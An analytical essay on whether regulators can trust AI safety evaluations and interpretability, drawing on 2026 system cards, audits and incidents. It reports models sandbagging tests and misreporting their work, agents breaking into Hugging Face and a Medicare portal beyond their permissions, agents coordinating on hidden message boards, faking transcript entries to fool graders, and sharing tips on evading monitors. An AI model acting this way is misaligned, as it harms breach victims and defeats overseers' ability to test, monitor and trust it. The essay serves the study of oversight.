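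OpenAI takes the problem seriously enough that its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has separate sections on *metagaming* in tests and in training. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone will judge its work instead of about the work itself. The next system card, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

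Biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave conflicting results. In OpenAI's own tests, scores for basic dangerous abilities fell slightly, and those for the most serious level rose slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside tester, found some gains and some losses, and two experts considered the model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back.

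This is only a guess, since the testers used different tasks and may have measured different things. But a model that holds back gets the same score as one that lacks the ability, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Testers would need to compare the model's results on tasks that look like tests and tasks that don't, or retrain it to do its best and test it again.

Obvious misbehaviour can be a good sign. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal what it had done, but was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that nobody can check this with ordinary tests before release, because the check requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A regulator therefore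 cannot interpret an improving score without knowing how the developer achieved it.

### Tests that changed a decision

Despite these weaknesses, tests have stopped companies from carrying out their plans. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI intended to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the model because of its internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

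Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Despite these improvements, OpenAI cancelled the launch one day before its annual developer conference because of what its testers found.

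The testers compared two models on the same tests, and the newer one did worse on the behaviour they cared about. They could establish this without a precise failure rate or a perfect proxy task. Evaluation awareness is also unlikely to have caused the result, since a model that recognises a safety test would probably behave better than usual.

However, OpenAI made the decision by its own standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out almost two months later. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that this version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but without a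 fixed standard outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or the standard changed.

In August, OpenAI also changed its plans after internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, saying it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra later received the Critical rating, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, with the same protections. OpenAI thus released both models with more safeguards after they scored high for dangerous abilities, whereas a bad result for behaviour stopped a release altogether.

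AISI's simulated networks provide the best evidence from outside the companies. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between 26 and 88 percent. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, consistent with a rate between 7 and 65 percent. Both ranges exclude zero, so the government knows that these models can complete the attack. If a model had failed all ten times, its true rate could still have been as high as 26 percent.

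AISI gives successive models the same task, so it can also measure change. An updated Claude Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded on the industrial control system after the earlier version had failed. Results are less clear when testers use different tasks. thezvi reports that AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the best models at cyberattacks, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. A simulated network is still a proxy, because staff in a real company may notice an intruder and respond. AISI cannot block a release, so its results matter only if companies or ministers act on them.

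### What a regulator could rely on

A regulator can already act when a model fails a safety test that comes close to the dangerous act itself. If a model completes a whole simulated attack or finds unknown flaws in real software, the regulator has good grounds to restrict who may use it, and waiting for a precise success rate would add little. Relying on a pass takes much more evidence, and the cases above suggest what testers would have to show.

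- The test detects the danger when it is present. Testers can check this by running it on a model that they have deliberately trained to have the ability, or to hide it.
- They tried as hard as a capable attacker would. This means stating the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power, and whether the safeguards were off.
- The conclusion stays the same under any reasonable way of scoring. METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max meets this condition and its result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not.
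- The number of trials supports the failure rate that the developer claims, and the trials resemble real use.
- The model behaves in the same way whether or not it recognises the test.

The results would also have to apply to the exact version on sale, since developers change models often. And the developer would have to commit in advance to what it will do at each score, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the result. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would amount to a *safety case*, a reasoned, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company admits that it will be hard to make such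 arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Someone other than the developer would have to check the evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to unfinished models, source code, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had said such checks require this sort of access, but OpenAI still chooses the evaluators.

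A regulator must also decide in advance what an inconclusive result means. If a developer may release a model unless a test shows it to be dangerous, an inconclusive result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol allows release, and weak tests favour the developer. The same result blocks release if the developer must first rule out the danger. OpenAI followed this stricter rule when it paused work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating. Under the stricter rule, developers will sometimes hold back harmless models, but they also have a commercial reason to improve their tests.

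## What can be learned from inside a model

Researchers could tell whether a model was holding back in a test if they knew how it arrived at its answers. Developers can already record every number a model computes, but they struggle to work out what the numbers mean.

### Why developers cannot read their own models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each layer in a series then uses the model's weights to update this list. Researchers call the updated lists *activations*. The model uses the last one to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

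Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its output and does nothing to keep its calculations easy for people to follow. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not choose the exact structure that results.

Researchers can examine one *neuron* at a time, meaning one of the numbers inside the model, and note which texts raise it. Anthropic's researchers found that some neurons responded to a single word or concept, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. The reason is *superposition*, in which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them.

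Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the first neuron's value is −0.5, a researcher cannot tell from that neuron alone whether the second or the third concept is present. Someone who knows the patterns and reads both neurons can identify any concept that appears alone. But if all three appear together, their values add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is present. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons in this way only because few concepts are active at once. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and nobody has a list of their patterns.

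### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest method is a *linear probe*, which detects a concept that researchers choose in advance. They collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the model's activations *x* for each one. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* to make *w*·*x* + *b* positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones.

Researchers search for concepts without labelled examples by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation from a few of them: *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a pattern and almost every *f* is zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of too many patterns. Researchers or another AI model then read the texts in which a pattern is active and name the pattern.

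Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns, called *features*, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote, rather than only being active when the bridge came up.

In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such features are useful in practice. They trained detectors for harmful requests on the activations of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, using 4,046 examples. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 new examples, some of which tried to get past safeguards with tricks that were not in the training data. They expected detectors built on a few features to handle the new tricks better than a linear probe, which might rely on accidental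 patterns in the training examples.

The probe had about a 99.9 percent chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, higher than any single-feature detector. Detectors with five or more features nearly matched the probe, though a small gap generally remained. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority after this and several similar results elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the method's apparent successes with simpler techniques.

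Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the experiment was weak evidence about whether autoencoders find real concepts, because even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not produce better detectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested that question more directly, using artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

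Autoencoders did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such cues before comparing the methods, and removing them probably helped the linear probe too.

Even a very good probe works best as a first filter. Suppose a probe catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The probe catches 99 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so someone has to check the flagged requests by another method. Probes also need labelled examples, and researchers have far fewer examples of models secretly deceiving their developers than of users making harmful requests.

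### Tracing the steps of an answer

Features show which concepts are active but not how one leads to another. A *circuit* is a chain of features that produces an answer. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a new way to read such intermediate steps. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would change what the model writes, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. They can use these averages to turn any new activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to use at some point.

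In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a Claude model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list of words they read from inside the model, though it was in neither the question nor the answer, "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. These replacements are stronger evidence than the word lists, since a word could appear on a list without affecting the answer.

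The lens also picked up signs of misconduct. Researchers had trained one model to sabotage code, and the lens listed "secretly" and "fraud" even when the code looked unremarkable. During an audit before release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared on the list as the model typed the false figures.

The patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a text, but it could barely do multi-step reasoning. The lens may therefore reveal a deliberate plan but miss a harmful habit that needs no such reasoning. It also detects only concepts whose names are a single token. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the safety results come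 from Anthropic's study of its own models.

Another Anthropic method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The training does not reward descriptions for being true, and many contain false details. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means.

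This worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

### Audits for planted flaws

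In these cases researchers already had a reason to be suspicious. To test whether researchers can find a flaw that nobody has described to them, one team can plant a flaw in a model and ask colleagues to look for it. Amodei reports that in a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, a "red team" gave a model a hidden problem and several "blue teams" investigated. More than one blue team found the problem, and some of these made good use of interpretability.

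Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model in Anthropic's auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its first stage of training included invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the automated graders that developers use in training. The biases ranged from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting faults in its graders.

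Earlier auditors who succeeded relied heavily on the training data. Marks noted that searching the data by meaning, without looking inside the model, also worked well. An outside inspector may not have that data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents that had different sets of tools. Agents that could read descriptions of the activations found the cause without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

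The method had weaknesses here too. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training found the invented research almost at once, and the descriptions gave them no advantage. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the hidden aim behind them all.

All these auditors knew the model had a flaw, so the game did not measure how often they would report a flaw in a sound model or declare a flawed one safe.

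### Effects on safety decisions

The clearest case of work on a model's internals correcting a safety result came before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed no misconduct on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern associated with test recognition from the model's activations, its misconduct rate rose to about 8 percent.

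A year earlier, the true rate might have been easier to see from behaviour alone. The 8 percent figure is a rough estimate, because the correction was partial and changing activations can have side effects. But a regulator who had seen only the original result would have been badly misled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations to look for cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it in writing. They found signs of this in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. As a check, they applied the method to 50 real coding sessions and flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations. However, in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method detected less suspicion than the model expressed in writing. The method is therefore useful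 for comparing tests but cannot show how often a model recognises one.

Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This helps to rule out simple misunderstanding as the cause, which affects how developers try to fix the problem.

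By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Interpretability had improved its understanding of particular behaviour, but the company attributed the change to what models had visibly done in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had lowered its ambitions from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific safety problems with measurable results (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team cites persistent errors in autoencoders and a tendency for models to compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. It recommends trying simple methods before complex ones. The correction to Sonnet 4.5's results came from a pattern calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

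### The model's written reasoning

Researchers can also read the *chain of thought*, the text that many models write before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, explains why this text can be informative. Most language models are *transformers*, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A model doing a long calculation therefore has to write intermediate results into the text for later steps to use. Models also often write down their reasoning when they don't need to, and have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating.

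A developer can run an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and blocks or reports suspicious actions. This takes less compute than decoding activations, and people can check the monitor's judgements by reading the same text. But a model can do short calculations within its layers without writing them out, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

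Korbak and colleagues warned that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their written reasoning was fragile. More training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. If developers train the reasoning itself to look acceptable, it may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. New designs could also let models reason at length without writing anything. They recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

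*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a reader can follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These measures are easy to apply, but a model could score well on both by writing a plausible justification that played no part in its decision.

In March 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported a result that seemed encouraging. OpenAI had tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks and found that they could not reliably follow simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, was less likely to include incriminating information, and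 sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's description of a "substantial decrease".

OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This may well be a real improvement, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to the missing evidence.

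Astra also uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. A company may gain an advantage over its competitors by giving up readable reasoning, so promises by individual companies to preserve it may not last.

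### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Interpretability has mostly provided evidence of particular flaws. As with tests, finding one flaw can justify a restriction, but approving a release requires good reason to believe that no serious flaw remains.

Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Whether that is enough to rule out a flaw depends on why the method misses things. Suppose a dangerous plan activates one telltale concept at five different moments. If each reading had an independent 81 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would miss all five about once in 4,000 cases. If the method could never detect 10 percent of concepts, the chance of missing the plan would be at least 10 percent no matter how often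 they looked.

Researchers without a full list of a model's concepts cannot easily tell which of these situations they are in. Using different methods helps only if their blind spots differ. Opus 4.6's activations revealed suspicions that did not appear in its writing, but on the blackmail test its writing revealed more than its activations, which suggests that it is useful to examine both.

Another approach is to show that a model could not carry out a dangerous plan without reasoning in writing, so that monitors would need to cover only that text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that developers would first need to test what the model can do without written reasoning, and then keep the text readable. The approach is promising because testers can switch off the written reasoning and measure the model's performance. The argument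 weakens as models get better at unwritten reasoning, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview already lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the abilities relevant to risk.

### What would meet Amodei's target

Since Amodei set his target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, researchers have used interpretability to trace faults to their source, find a goal planted in a model without access to its training data, and show that a perfect test score was false. These results go beyond what he described in 2025. But none of the studies above measured how often auditors miss a flaw when they do not know whether the model has one.

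A blind trial could measure this. An independent group would plant flaws in some models and leave others alone, and auditors would have to identify the flawed ones. The table assumes auditors find every planted flaw. The last column also assumes that half of all models are flawed and that auditors wrongly flag 5 percent of sound ones.

| Flawed models, all detected | Lowest detection rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Chance that a model is flawed after passing, at that rate |
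|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 32% |
| 10 | 74% | 21% |
| 29 | 90% | 9% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

Five successes out of five would be barely enough to show that the auditors detect most of the flaws used in the trial. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model would want many more successes. The flaws would also have to be of different kinds, since testing 29 versions of the same hidden aim would reveal little about whether the auditors could detect other problems.

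The trial should include models trained to hide flaws from the auditors' tools, and these models should be about as capable as those on sale. A second group of auditors, limited to ordinary tests, would show how much interpretability adds. The trial would need repeating for major new designs, because a method that works on one design may fail on the next.

Planted flaws may still be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Developers could check this by taking older models whose faults were discovered only after testing or release, mixing them with models that have no known serious fault, and giving them all to auditors who do not know their history. If the auditors identified the faulty ones, interpretability would have provided the early warning that Amodei hopes for.

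## Whether the science is catching up

A blind trial of auditors, like any other study, would describe the models that existed at the time. In the earlier calculation, how useful such findings are to a government depended on how fast researchers learn, how often new models replace the ones they studied, and how much of what they learned still applies to the new models. There are fairly good figures for how often models are replaced, but hardly any for how much of the knowledge still applies afterwards.

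### How quickly models and tests are replaced

Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The earlier calculation assumed two months between generations, which gave researchers slightly too much time. At seven weeks, with the other invented numbers unchanged, they gain about 16 units of knowledge per generation instead of 20. To reach the 60 units that the government needs, about 73 percent of their knowledge would have to carry over from one generation to the next, up from two thirds.

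Seven weeks is only a rough guide to how quickly findings go out of date. A hospital does not switch models whenever a competitor takes the lead, so a study stays useful for as long as people use the model it covers. But a ranking of public models leaves out those that companies do not release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

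Tests stay useful for longer than models stay in the lead. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, and about 14 months later the best models could solve nearly all of it. At the median pace, the lead would have changed eight or nine times in that period. If a replacement takes six months to write and check, its designers have to begin within eight months of the old test's launch to have it ready in time.

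Saturation matters less for a test of a dangerous ability, because if the leading models all complete a simulated attack, the regulator already knows the danger exists. But the test can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

The speed of learning is harder to measure. One indication is how long people took to discover that AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both disclosed such cases in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the dates for three incidents or groups of incidents.

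| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (suspicious activity), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | By 16 July (breach), 20 July (OpenAI's part) | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's part) |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
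| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 23 September |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the Claude dates from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Medicare dates are less precise and come from the press, mainly Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covers the prime minister's announcement.

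Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems within days. In the other cases, the public learned what had happened about three to four months after the earliest breach, by which time the leading model had probably changed at least once. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had attacked, and neither had noticed the attack.

The Medicare agent was researching Australian health spending for an internal OpenAI evaluation when it worked around access controls. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds mainly spending statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of its agents' activity, which it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Australian authorities on 10 September, at least ten days after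 it found out.

Anthropic also started looking because of Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring and a proper check of internet access would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Finding the incidents required no new science, so this part of the delay should be fairly easy to shorten.

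OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in a store of software packages and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the same activity, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

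OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. The messages were first seen 46 days before the break-in, almost as long as a leading model typically stays in the lead. OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. But the system's designers already knew about this incident, which makes it easier to catch.

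Outsiders can sometimes find such behaviour without a company's records. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Over about two months, the agents had used the wiki to exchange tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, but Fortune's article did not appear until September. The researchers could investigate because the agents had left their messages on a public website.

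### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

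METR also described how the agents had organised themselves. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Some 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents were running out of time, others recruited them for experiments that were useful to the group but likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds.

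Each agent had been told to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags.

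OpenAI's own report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Which explanation is right affects what developers should do next. If the agents were after answers, storing the answers somewhere safer would remove much of the reason to steal them. If they were trying to deceive a grader, similar behaviour could arise on any task with an automated grader. METR's explanation is more convincing because the agents could already produce the answers, though METR studied a narrower period.

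METR also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader. METR could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. This excluded the earlier message boards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the questions that matter most for predicting how the next model will behave. The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack.

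The investigation was possible because the agents discussed their plans openly, both on the board and in their written reasoning. In a thread archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that understanding such incidents is difficult and will probably get harder. An investigator writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That last point is a guess about future models, but it would become more plausible if developers adopted designs whose reasoning people cannot read.

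### What carries over to the next model

General findings about how models misbehave seem to hold up over time. Models have been *reward hacking*, or finding unintended ways to earn a high score, for at least a decade, and OpenAI writes that all current frontier language models do it. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

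The conditions that provoke misbehaviour may also carry over between models. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. A developer can therefore expect trouble whenever it gives a persistent agent an impossible task, even if it has never tested that model.

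Findings about how a particular model will act seem to go out of date faster. In Anthropic's incidents, three models found signs that their targets were real companies. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Someone who had studied only Opus 4.7 would have wrongly predicted the newest model's behaviour. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions, because the models faced different situations and the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

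A finding going out of date can be good news, because findings about a fault should stop being true once developers correct it. OpenAI's test for attacks on forbidden targets recorded such a change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The test could be reused on Astra, but it couldn't show whether Astra had lost the tendency to attack such targets or had become better at recognising the test.

A model's training history also helps predict its behaviour. The agents that started a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier boards were in use. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made the agents more likely to think of it later. A researcher who knew this could have predicted the behaviour, but outsiders rarely see training records.

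Facchini's repeat audit tracked how well a finding about one kind of bias lasted. Researchers could extend this to other safety findings by repeating, say, 40 published studies, each on the successor to the model it tested. If 32 of the findings still held, the true share would probably lie between 65 and 90 percent. That would show that most such findings survive a new generation of models, but not whether the share exceeds the 73 percent in the calculation above.

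### Automated research and the supply of evaluators

AI systems may themselves speed up safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do research on making models behave as intended, had mitigated all ten failures chosen as targets. This is encouraging for faults that people have already identified, but it provides little evidence about whether such systems can discover a fault nobody has identified, as the Hugging Face investigators had to do.

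In the calculation, doubling the speed of research would cut the share of knowledge that must carry over from 73 to 46 percent. But companies can use the same kind of automation to build new models, and if that halved the time between generations, the share would return to 73 percent. Automated research therefore narrows the gap only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up development.

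METR's investigation shows both the benefits and drawbacks of AI help. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and 65 years of full-time work to read them all. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis within six days.

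The results were often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers, though they did not catch it lying.

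The computing for this work cost about $400,000, which OpenAI provided as free credits. METR took no payment, but few outside groups could have afforded the investigation without the company's help. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on a developer for data, computing power and future invitations is in a weaker position than an inspector with legal powers.

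Governments are building some testing capacity of their own. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, 11 jurisdictions have AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These arrangements give governments an earlier look at models before release, but they may not cover prototypes that developers use only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The number of institutes is also a poor measure of capacity, because it does not show how many skilled people or how much computing power each one has.

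### Where the gap is narrowing

Casper and Mindermann write that AI capabilities, use and revenues are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. They base this on expert judgement and do not measure the gap. They are probably right overall, but the situation varies by risk.

The gap is probably narrowing for misbehaviour that leaves clear traces in a company's records, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. Developers took months to find the earlier incidents of 2026, but Anthropic needed only two days once it searched. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. Progress could reverse if models' reasoning becomes less readable or if agents get better at faking their transcripts.

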